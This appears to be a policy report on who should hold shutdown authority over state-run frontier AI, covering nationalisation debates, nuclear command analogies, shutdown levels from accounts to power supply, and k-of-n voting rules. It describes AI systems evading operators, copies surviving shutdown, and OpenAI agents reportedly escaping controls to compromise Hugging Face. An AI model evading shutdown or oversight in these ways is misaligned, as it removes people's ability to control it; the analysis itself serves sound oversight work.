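# Who should hold the off-switch for a handful of state-run frontier AI systems

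## What it means to hold the off-switch of a state-run AI

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 paper from the think tank Center for American Progress, Adam Conner uses the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". He puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

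Such a system consists of model weights and the machines that run them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in files that people can copy. The machines are in data centres, large buildings with specialised chips and the power and cooling they need. Whoever has a usable copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

A state-run frontier AI system would be one that a government owns or directly commands. Its off-switch is everything that lets someone stop it on command, including the cables and codes, the law that makes the order valid, and the staff who carry it out. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI the idea is still "more of an aspiration than a reality". The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill still in committee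 in September 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. But *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

As of December 2026, companies hold the strongest models, so nobody can study how a government has held the off-switch of one. The evidence comes instead from nuclear command, emergency law, shared cryptographic keys, bills and proposals, and recent government orders to companies.

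### What a government might mean by running one

Ownership is the most familiar form of control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July. A 5 percent stake gives a shareholder a claim on profits but not the power to order a data centre shut down. Even a majority owner would have to work through directors and managers to do that.

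A government can command an AI system without owning it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to bring their models into military work. Such contracts let a government use a model on agreed terms, but the US government also has the power to compel companies to put its orders ahead of those of other customers, which a president can do under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

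The third form is custody of the weights, which probably matters most for the off-switch. If a government holds a copy in its own secure facility, it can run the model without the company's help, and the company can no longer stop it from doing so. A state could hold the weights of a firm in which it owns no shares, or own half of a firm without having a copy of its weights.

The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalisation" obscures as much as it explains. The essay breaks it into custody, authority over release, control of access and the final right to decide, and places formal seizure at the far end of a long scale. China sits elsewhere on that scale because Beijing can already shape its companies through party channels, security reviews, model registration and the allocation of computing power, which the essay calls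 "state steering". It therefore has less need to seize them, and a takeover that drove out the best researchers could leave it with a weaker laboratory. Beijing might therefore hold an off-switch in practice long before it took ownership of any company.

### The argument over state control

Spencer Ackerman, an American national security journalist, argues for taking over the AI companies. He starts from industry leaders' own claims that AI is a strategic resource and, in Altman's case, comparable to the atomic bomb. If they are right, Ackerman argues in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, AI is too important to leave with a handful of billionaires, and only the state has the power to take it from them. A year later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) called this a "sovereignty question" and wanted the owners to receive nothing.

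The proposed legal tool for taking over AI is the Defense Production Act, which may not be strong enough. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the part of the Act on requisitioning property lapse. Ackerman concedes that outright nationalisation may be impossible under what remains. The fallback is to use contract terms just short of confiscation and rely on courts' reluctance to intervene when a government invokes national security. Ackerman discusses taking AI from its owners at length but says almost nothing about who in the government would then decide when to stop it. Because the Act requires the president to determine that a resource is scarce or essential, the president would in practice be the first to hold a seized system.

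Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that market competition shows which ideas work. Once the state co-owns AI systems, officials must choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, so political judgement replaces competition. Thierer also sees dangers to speech and to freedom more generally, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

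Most of this concerns who should build and sell AI. It is compatible with an off-switch, because a general rule could include an emergency power to halt a dangerous system that stays in private hands. The point about speech applies more directly to the off-switch. If many people write, search and argue with the help of a few systems, a government that can switch those systems off has power over public debate, no matter who owns them.

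Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, doubted in 2024 that the choice would ever be so stark. It forecast that the United States would gradually take control of frontier AI, adding policy levers as its security worries grew, and would turn to total nationalisation only as a last resort. The industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding, its leading firms were among the largest in the world, and a takeover would meet heavy legal and political resistance. These are obstacles for a government that still regards AI as an industry, but one that feared for the country's survival might push through them.

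So far events have mostly followed the forecast. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order provides for classified tests of models' cyberattack capabilities and a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. It expressly does not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026),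 that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases.

All this has been more informal than in the forecast. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The framework that the order called for was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outright nationalisation also remains possible. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned fellow executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026). But a government could also gradually come to hold an off-switch without ever deciding who should hold it.

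### Stopping, running and directing

Stop authority is the recognised right to order a system halted or restricted. Run authority is the recognised right to let it start, continue or restart. Authority to direct, which is separate from both, is the right to decide what the system does while it runs, for whom and within what limits. A holder is any person, office or state whose consent counts towards a decision to stop or run the system.

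In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who could direct the use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic had deployed Claude in classified government settings but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to keep the model running on its own terms and objected to a supplier's veto over lawful uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, and Senators Warren and Kim condemned the threat as extortion.

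The GPT-5.6 episode comes closer to run authority, since OpenAI held back a product until the government agreed. It is an imperfect example because the government's consent determined how widely OpenAI released the model, and a company can run a model internally without releasing it.

There are practical reasons to treat the power to stop a system separately from the power to run it. Someone who can only stop a system can do damage by halting it wrongly, but cannot use it. Someone who can also restart it can undo a stop that others thought necessary, perhaps within minutes. An arrangement that lets many people stop the system may therefore not be cautious if one person can restart it. Any proposal for an off-switch has to name who can stop the system and who can restart it.

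In practice, the power to stop a system or let it run also becomes power to direct it. A holder whose consent the system needs to run can attach conditions, and a holder who can stop it can threaten to do so. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, finds it easy to imagine an administration secretly demanding control over what models may say as a condition of releasing them. Formal rules that limit a holder to stopping the system or letting it run will not prevent this unless someone else can see the conditions.

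### Three ways an arrangement can fail

Capture means that one faction or interest gains control of the holders and uses their authority for its own ends. Conner describes a hypothetical administration that secretly declares the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the latest models before an election, and leaves the Democratic committee out. Nobody would need to break into anything, because the process would be working as its controllers intended.

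Capture can also begin when staff start answering to someone else. Staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, formally an independent division, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This does not prove capture, but if such a centre held the off-switch, its legal independence would be weak evidence that it was exercising its own judgement.

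Paralysis is the holders' inability to reach a needed decision in time. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a study of nuclear and cyber command, describes field commanders who come under attack while the political authorities delay their response. Similarly, a committee could still be arguing over the evidence while an AI system keeps doing whatever alarmed its operators.

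A single point of failure is one person, device or channel whose loss or corruption defeats the whole arrangement. Feaver and Geers give the example of a president who is disabled by sudden illness or a surprise attack before he or she can begin to manage a war. The usual remedy is to add people or channels, but each addition creates another target for capture or another approval to wait for.

### The always/never problem

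Nuclear planners have faced a similar conflict since the 1940s. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named it the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes it as the need for weapons to "always" launch when a legitimate authority orders it, but "never" without a legal order.

Both demands exist for serious reasons. Feaver (2017) told the Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that an enemy who believes a first strike could make the arsenal unusable has an incentive to strike early, so the arsenal needs expensive communications and constant training. One accidental or unauthorised detonation could start a war that ends a civilisation, so the arsenal also needs codes that authenticate orders, sensors that keep a dropped bomb from exploding, and permissive action links, which are locks that leave a stolen weapon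 inert.

Protecting against one failure tends to make the other more likely. If a president authorises lower commanders in advance to fire, an attack on the capital no longer prevents the country from retaliating, but a confused or disobedient officer can start a war. Feaver thinks no single balance is best and that leaders must keep adjusting it as technology and threats change.

An off-switch should work whenever its proper holders order a stop, and at no other time. It can fail by not halting a system that ought to be halted (a missed stop), or by halting one that ought to have kept running, through error, sabotage or abuse (a false stop). If many officials can each stop the system alone, missed stops become rare, but anyone who wants to cause a false stop needs to deceive, bribe or impersonate only one of them. Requiring all of them to agree makes false stops less likely, but then one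 unreachable official can keep a dangerous system running.

Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could depend on a keep-alive signal, so that it stops working if no message arrives from the authorities within, say, a minute. Because the system's permission to run expires unless the holders of the off-switch renew it, this design guards well against holders who are dead, cut off or unable to agree. It also lets an enemy stop the system by jamming the signal. Feaver distinguishes a weapon that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", meaning that it is useless when its owner needs it. A frontier system that shuts down when the signal drops has failed safe if the system itself was the danger, but has failed impotent if the country was relying on it to defend its networks.

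Feaver warned the Senate of a "paradox of control": the more tightly superiors restrict subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to build workarounds, which their superiors may not know about. Engineers whose AI system halts every time a signal flickers will be tempted to build workarounds too, and the off-switch may then work in every drill but fail when it is needed. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third requirement alongside "always" and "never", and it often conflicts with both. An off-switch run by a small group of engineers could be quick and hard to fool, yet leave an elected government with no say in its use.

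The nuclear analogy has an important limit, because a nuclear control mostly prevents an action, while an off-switch ends one already under way. Doing nothing is therefore no longer the cautious choice. Feaver thinks the best nuclear reforms give a president and advisers more time to deliberate, but an AI system keeps running while the holders of its off-switch deliberate. Nitzberg expects that they may have to decide before they have all the facts. They will also have reasons to wait. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a shutdown has competitive and operational drawbacks, and that the incentives to use a kill switch are poor even where one is trivial to build.

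Decisions about the off-switch would also arise more often than decisions about using nuclear weapons. Since 1945 the American military has prepared for nuclear war without fighting one. But the country's computer networks, as Feaver and Geers observe, are under some form of attack almost all the time, and the country tolerates a good deal of low-level damage. A frontier AI system in daily use would be more like the networks. The people holding its off-switch would face a stream of ambiguous incidents, many of which would call for isolating one part of the system or restricting one use. They would get far more practice than any nuclear commander, and far more chances to grow used to warnings.

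Unlike a detonation, a mistaken stop is often reversible, because someone can restart the system and lose only the hours it was off. In ordinary times, this is a reason to make stopping the system easier than launching a missile, and to require more agreement for a restart than for a stop. The reason is much weaker when hospitals, power grids or air defences depend on the system, or when the people with authority to restart it cannot agree.

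## What a shutdown order has to reach

A signed stop order has no effect until someone who controls the machinery carries it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls whoever has that control the "intervention owner". This may be a landlord, an internet provider or a power company rather than the AI system's developer or owner, so whoever has the authority to order a stop often depends on people who work for someone else.

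Before sending the order, the holder's staff have to know where the incident is coming from and which measure would halt it with the least disruption. They also need to know who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. Refineries and chemical plants have long had answers to these questions. Their automatic safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and the valves are always in the same place. But an AI system may run on thousands of chips in several buildings, and whoever notices the trouble may not know which building's operators to call.

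The person who receives the order must then make sure that it is genuine, because forging an order is an easy way to cause a false stop. The next step is to stop the system, and the last is to check that it has stopped. A manager who reports that the servers are off can vouch for only one building, and the system has not stopped if a copy of the model is running in another.

### From one account to the power supply

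A shutdown order can take effect at any of several levels. The table lists them from closest to the user to closest to the power station.

| Level | Who controls it | A narrow action | A blunt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The company or agency that offers the model | Suspend one account | Close the service to everyone |
| Credentials | Whoever issues the passwords and digital keys | Revoke one agent's keys | Revoke every key the system uses |
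| Model | Whoever runs the weights, usually the developer | End one session | Stop every running copy |
| Chips | The data-centre operator, and perhaps the chip maker or a regulator | Disconnect one chip | Disable all of them |
| Network | Internet providers, exchanges and the site's operator | Block one internet address | Cut every connection |
| Building | The data-centre operator | Shut down one row of servers | Shut down the site |
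| Electricity | The utility, the grid operator and whoever runs the generators | Cut one circuit | Cut both grid and on-site power |

Measures further down the table do not always do more damage. Disconnecting one chip affects far fewer people than closing a popular service, and Feldgoise and colleagues stress that each level has both targeted and broad options. The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block an address or restrict access. If an agent has left its contained environment without its deployer noticing, several organisations may have to take broader measures together.

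Some of the narrow tools are already on sale. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Most controls on the chips themselves are still proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips and limits on interconnects, the fast links that let thousands of chips work as one machine. Another proposal is a chip licence that lapses unless a manufacturer or regulator renews it.

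A shutdown order can cut off more people than it targets. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality at scale, so it had to cut off everyone, which amounted to a global shutdown, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. Off-switch holders who want narrower options in an emergency need to have engineers build them beforehand.

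The episode also shows that a shutdown can be easy when the company cooperates and runs the servers itself. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. A worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible.

### The escalation ladder

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, ask what US authorities could do if an AI system had escaped its operators' control. They set out a ladder of six steps, each of which can fail for its own reason:

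1. The developer or deployer detects the problem. This fails if nobody is watching carefully enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network and revokes its credentials. Some of those credentials may be unknown to any human.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on machines that the developer does not control.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
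5. The authorities compel internet companies and the data-centre operator to cut the network connections. They have to reach many private parties, a single missed path can defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested.
6. The utility, grid operator or government disconnects the site from the electrical grid. Backup power may keep it going, or the system may have access to computers outside the United States.

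The failures may not be independent of one another, because a capable system might mislead or evade the people operating it.

The paper focuses mainly on moderate emergencies. Officials might quickly override legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened, but a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify is a harder case. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. The developer's contract covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no technical control over the adapted agent.

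Even finding the machines may be hard. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

If the authorities decided to cut the power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law", according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). It explains that the grid's rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, or for a computing site that endangers people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the system could be running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route when private firms refuse to act, and the grid "at best a weak backstop".

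This finding is about how quickly the supply can be cut lawfully. A frightened governor might phone a utility and ask it to cut the supply, and the utility might agree. But its engineers would have a few minutes to decide whether to break the law for someone who might have no right to ask, and some would wait for a lawyer.

Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system, when the gap is in how to carry out that decision. The criticism applies to state-run systems too, because even a carefully chosen group of holders cannot carry out a shutdown if it cannot get anyone to the generators.

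### Why cutting the power may not be enough

Large data centres commonly have batteries that take over when the grid fails, and generators that start soon afterwards. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

In Northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually dense, those in Fairfax County once all switched to their generators at the same time, and the grid operator and the local utility scrambled to prevent widespread blackouts, according to Quartz (2026). In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environment department. An AI system that was continuously causing harm could do a great deal of damage in that time.

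Some sites may barely need the grid. Axios reported in *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) that 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, plan to build their own power supply, such as gas turbines. Local opposition and doubts about reliability may stop some of them. The government also sometimes wants data centres to keep running off the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

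To shut down a site by cutting its power, someone also has to stop the generators, which are normally inside the fence. The authorities can block fuel deliveries and wait, or send people in. But a team that can reach the generators can probably reach the servers too, and switching those off is more precise.

A sudden disconnection also causes problems for everyone else on the grid, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. A large drop in demand can upset the grid much as the loss of a power station can. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes the loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Officials who deliberately cut off a big site would therefore have to reach and persuade the grid operator as well.

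### When the state owns the site

The Brown paper is about privately owned AI. If a government owned the building, the machines and the weights, it would have far fewer people to compel. It would know where the machines were, and the site's manager would be an official or contractor under orders, who could shut down the servers without waiting for a judge. On a military base, the government might also own the generators and cables, and the utility could be the only outsider left to compel.

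Several organisations share the steps of the Brown ladder, so if a developer refuses to act, a cloud provider or data-centre operator still can. Under state ownership, one chain of command may run through almost every step, which would remove this safeguard. The government could then shut a system down faster, but a commander who wanted to keep it running could block all of those steps.

Secrecy makes a shutdown order harder to deliver and check. Few people would know what a classified site was running. An official outside the programme might have formal authority to shut a system down but lack the clearance to learn that anything had gone wrong. After ordering a shutdown, the official would have to rely on the programme's staff to confirm that it had happened.

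A classified system may also have an air gap, meaning that nothing connects it to outside networks. An air gap contains the system well and already does much of what a network cutoff is supposed to do, but it also blocks any remote stop command. Someone inside the building has to receive the order by some other channel and obey it. The keep-alive signal that Nitzberg suggested would need its own line into the site, which attackers could try to use.

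A state that relied on the system would probably keep spare copies elsewhere, so that a flood or a missile could not shut it down. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes a deliberate shutdown more likely to fail, because the order has to reach every copy. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) already treats the continuity of computing as a national security priority, because data centre interruptions can put vital national functions at risk.

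Dependence on an AI system would be the hardest obstacle to shutting it down. In an early example from June 2026, the US Justice Department sided with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a lawsuit brought by the civil rights organisation NAACP over pollution from a gas-burning data centre. The department argued that the site was vital to military operations (Stan, 2026, *xAI's polluting turbines are 'vital' to war, DOJ argues*). The Pentagon said that xAI's model, Grok, had helped to strike 2,000 targets in Iran and that the data centre was too important to switch off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*).

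The suit was about air pollution, and the government wanted xAI to win, so the government's statements are weak evidence of how much the military would lose without Grok. They are better evidence of the objections that anyone trying to stop a military AI system will hear. Officials who defend a private company's data centre in these terms would probably defend their own at least as firmly.

Civilian users can become dependent too. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. If hospitals and ministries have no such plan, many holders of the off-switch would put off the decision, because the disruption would be certain and the danger only suspected.

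### Slowing, suspending and going back

Milder measures make that choice less stark. The AI Kill Switch Act would let regulators match their response to the severity of a threat by throttling a model's capabilities, limiting access, suspending operations or ordering a complete shutdown, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors.

Throttling keeps the system running, but more slowly or with fewer abilities. Operators might cap the number of tasks it can take on or remove its access to certain tools. This slows any harm the system is doing while investigators look for the cause, with little loss to users if the alarm was false.

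Suspension halts the work but leaves it ready to resume. OpenAI adopted a version of this after its AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When an automated monitor raises an alert, the staff on call must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A government could not simply copy this rule for a system that helps to run air defences, because 30 minutes could be too long to leave a fault running, and pausing the system because staff are unsure could be too dangerous.

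Operators can also return to an earlier version. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an op-ed on military AI, argues that the government should have the contractual and technical authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version or go back to a previous one. Freezing a version prevents an update from changing the system's behaviour mid-mission. Going back can fix a fault that an update introduced, but not one that was there from the start, and it does nothing about passwords an intruder has already stolen.

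The op-ed also calls for essential operations to continue if the relationship with the supplier breaks down, which requires a backup. A second copy of the same model is the easiest backup to build, but it probably has the same flaw. A different model, simpler software or human staff would be less likely to share that flaw but may do the job less well. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the government version of Grok has features found in no other frontier model (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). If that is true, the military could not hand all of Grok's work to a rival. It would have to decide beforehand which tasks it could give up, and practise working without them.

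Stopping in stages can also be safer than stopping at once. An emergency stop at a chemical plant may have to leave the cooling pumps on. Similarly, an AI agent that loses power halfway through reconfiguring an electricity network could leave the network in a worse state than if the agent had never started or had been allowed to finish. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School described a kill switch to Hall as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system, and thought it would be useless to a company that had not set its policies in advance.

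A weakness of graded measures is that reluctant holders can always choose the mildest. They can throttle a system they ought to halt and say they have acted. One precaution is to decide in advance how long a milder measure may last before someone must either show that it has worked or move to a stronger one.

### Stopping without deleting

Even a complete shutdown leaves the model's weights on disk, and engineers can load them again. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights after certain incidents, along with telemetry (records of what the system was doing), so that investigators could work out what had happened.

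There are further reasons to keep the weights of a state-run system. A mistaken stop can be reversed only if the weights survive. Without them, the government might need months and a great deal of money to train a replacement, and officials who knew that would be slower to order a stop. Deletion is also less final than it seems, because nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

How a system is shut down also affects how much evidence survives. Chips lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off, so an abrupt cut can destroy part of the record of what the system was doing. An orderly suspension gives staff time to save that record.

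If the government keeps the weights after a shutdown, a faction that disagrees with the order could load them on other machines and keep running the model. The government therefore needs to guard the weights as carefully as it guarded the running system, perhaps by encrypting them so that nobody can restart the model without a key.

### The switch as a target

If a government builds a switch into its AI system, an enemy may learn to use it. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* raised this objection to a 2024 proposal for chips that regulators could disable remotely. Hackers would be tempted to target the mechanism, and reactionary governments could use it to shut down projects. A July 2026 op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, attacked the AI Kill Switch Act for the reason in its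 title. The danger is greater for a state-run system, because a country planning an attack would gain a lot by switching off its opponent's AI an hour beforehand.

The Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door that let officials read private data, is a discouraging precedent. The think tank CNAS (2024) recalls that the chip had severe security and privacy flaws, although its purported aim was to increase security. CNAS still thinks hardware controls can work, citing a security module that helps deter theft by letting only legitimate software start on a device. It wants the US government to fund research into securing such hardware.

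*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering among the open research challenges, and says that it may have to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. A state-run system would attract such attackers. Until that protection exists, a government that relied only on switches inside the chips would be taking a considerable risk.

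Another reply is that an attacker would gain less from breaking an off-switch than from breaking the Clipper chip, whose back door led to private data. Breaking a mechanism that can only stop a system causes an outage, which staff can end if restarting requires separate permission that the attacker lacks. This is a good answer in peacetime, but an outage may be all the attacker wants in the first hour of a war.

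A system can be sabotaged even if it has no built-in off-switch, since anyone who takes over the administrators' accounts at a data centre may already be able to shut down its servers. A built-in switch gives attackers another way to do this, and the added risk depends on the design. A remote command to the chips could stop thousands of machines in seconds, but an attacker could try to forge it from another country. An attacker would need someone inside to misuse a manual switch in a guarded room, but the government would also need someone there who was awake, believed the order and was willing to carry it out.

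## How many people must agree to stop or to run

Anyone holding an off-switch can be asleep, disbelieve a genuine warning or act on a forged one. The usual protection is to name several holders and decide how many of them must agree. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n holders are enough to act. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. This is a one-of-one rule. A nuclear launch crew whose two members must act together follows a two-of-two rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals under which certain operations would need approval from all or a majority of a set of governments.

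Every such rule allows some missed stops and some false stops. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how many.

### Three holders

Let p be the chance that a holder backs a stop when the system ought to be halted, and q the chance that the same holder backs a stop when it ought to keep running. A holder may fail to back a needed stop for many reasons, such as being out of reach, misreading the evidence or losing nerve, and p takes in all of them. If the holders decide independently, then:

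- missed stop = P(Bin(n, p) < k), the chance that fewer than k holders back a stop that is needed
- false stop = P(Bin(n, q) ≥ k), the chance that at least k holders back a stop that is not

Bin(n, p) is the number of holders who agree when each of n holders independently agrees with probability p, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, a single holder misses 10% of needed stops and orders a stop in 5% of false alarms. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for the off-switch of an AI system.

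If three holders can each stop the system alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing a needed stop and a 5% chance of stopping the system on a false alarm, the chance that all three miss a needed stop is 0.1³, or 0.1%. However, the chance that at least one of them stops the system on a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

If two of the three holders must agree, a needed stop fails when at least two of them fail, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The chance of a false stop is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. If all three must agree, the chance that a needed stop fails rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, and the chance of a false stop falls to 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

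The last two columns of the table show what would happen over 10,000 alarms if 1% of them were real.

| Rule | Missed-stop rate | False-stop rate | Missed stops in 100 real alarms | False stops in 9,900 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 5% | 10 | 495 |
| One of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.1 | 1,412 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2.8 | 72 |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 27.1 | 1 |

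Requiring two of three holders to agree makes both kinds of error less likely than relying on a single holder, so adding people need not mean trading one error for the other. With the number of holders fixed at three, however, changing how many must agree makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

Moving from two-of-three to one-of-three prevents 2.7 missed stops and causes 1,340 more false ones, a ratio of about 496. The move is therefore worthwhile only if a missed stop is more than about 500 times as bad as a false one. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 3 for moving from three-of-three to two-of-three. On these figures, two-of-three is the best of the three-holder rules when a missed stop is between about 3 and 500 times as bad as a false one.

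The break-even ratio is as high as 500 because one-of-three and two-of-three give different results only when exactly one holder wants to stop. That happens in 2.7% of real emergencies and 13.5% of false alarms, so a lone vote is five times as likely in a false alarm. False alarms also outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, so only about one lone vote in 500 comes during a real emergency. If one alarm in ten were real, the break-even ratio would fall to about 45, and if one in a thousand were, it would rise to about 5,000. Better alarms could therefore matter as much as the choice of k.

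If a system might do catastrophic harm and a false stop would mean a few hours' outage, a missed stop could easily do more than 500 times as much harm as a false one. For a system running air defences during a crisis, the ratio could be far lower. A government with several frontier systems would therefore have little reason to use the same k for all of them, and might want to change a system's k in wartime.

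### Firms and juries

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways of organising decision-makers who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a "polyarchy", a project that one firm rejects goes to another, and either can accept it. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau passes projects up to a higher one, and both must approve. The polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones.

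If the "project" is a stop, a one-of-n rule is a polyarchy and an n-of-n rule is a hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz compare the two to relays wired in parallel and in series. In reliability theory, the engineering study of how systems fail, both are examples of k-out-of-n systems, which work as long as at least k of their n parts work.

Sah and Stiglitz later worked out the best k for a committee in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). The best k depends on how common good projects are, how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often each member makes it. Applied to the three-holder example, their condition gives the same break-even ratios of about 3 and 500.

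They also show that k should rise as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. If members are equally prone to both errors, k should rise by one for every two new members. The holders in the example are more likely to miss an emergency than to back a needless stop, so for them k should rise a little more slowly.

If k stays at one, adding holders quickly makes false stops more likely. With q at 0.05, ten holders who can each stop the system alone would halt it in 40% of false alarms, and twenty would do so in 64%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this does not require bad motives. If several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on a sincere judgement of the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best. The same applies to starting a system.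 If any one of twenty officials could restart it, the most optimistic of them would in effect decide.

The case for large groups goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet. His jury theorem of 1785 concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between a correct option and an incorrect one. If each member is right more than half the time, and members err independently of one another, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. In the example, going from two-of-three to three-of-five would cut missed stops from 2.8% to 0.9%, and false stops from 0.7% to 0.1%.

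Thresholds other than a majority can work too. Sah and Stiglitz note that a very large committee makes almost no mistakes if k/n lies between q and p, which here means any threshold between 5% and 90% of the holders. Requiring everyone to agree is always outside this range, and letting any one holder act is outside it once there are more than twenty holders.

### When all the holders fail together

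Condorcet's result depends heavily on votes being independent, which is unlikely among the holders of an off-switch. Keeping them apart and having them vote in secret would not be enough to make their votes independent. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, training and concepts, or are in the same noisy, overheated room.

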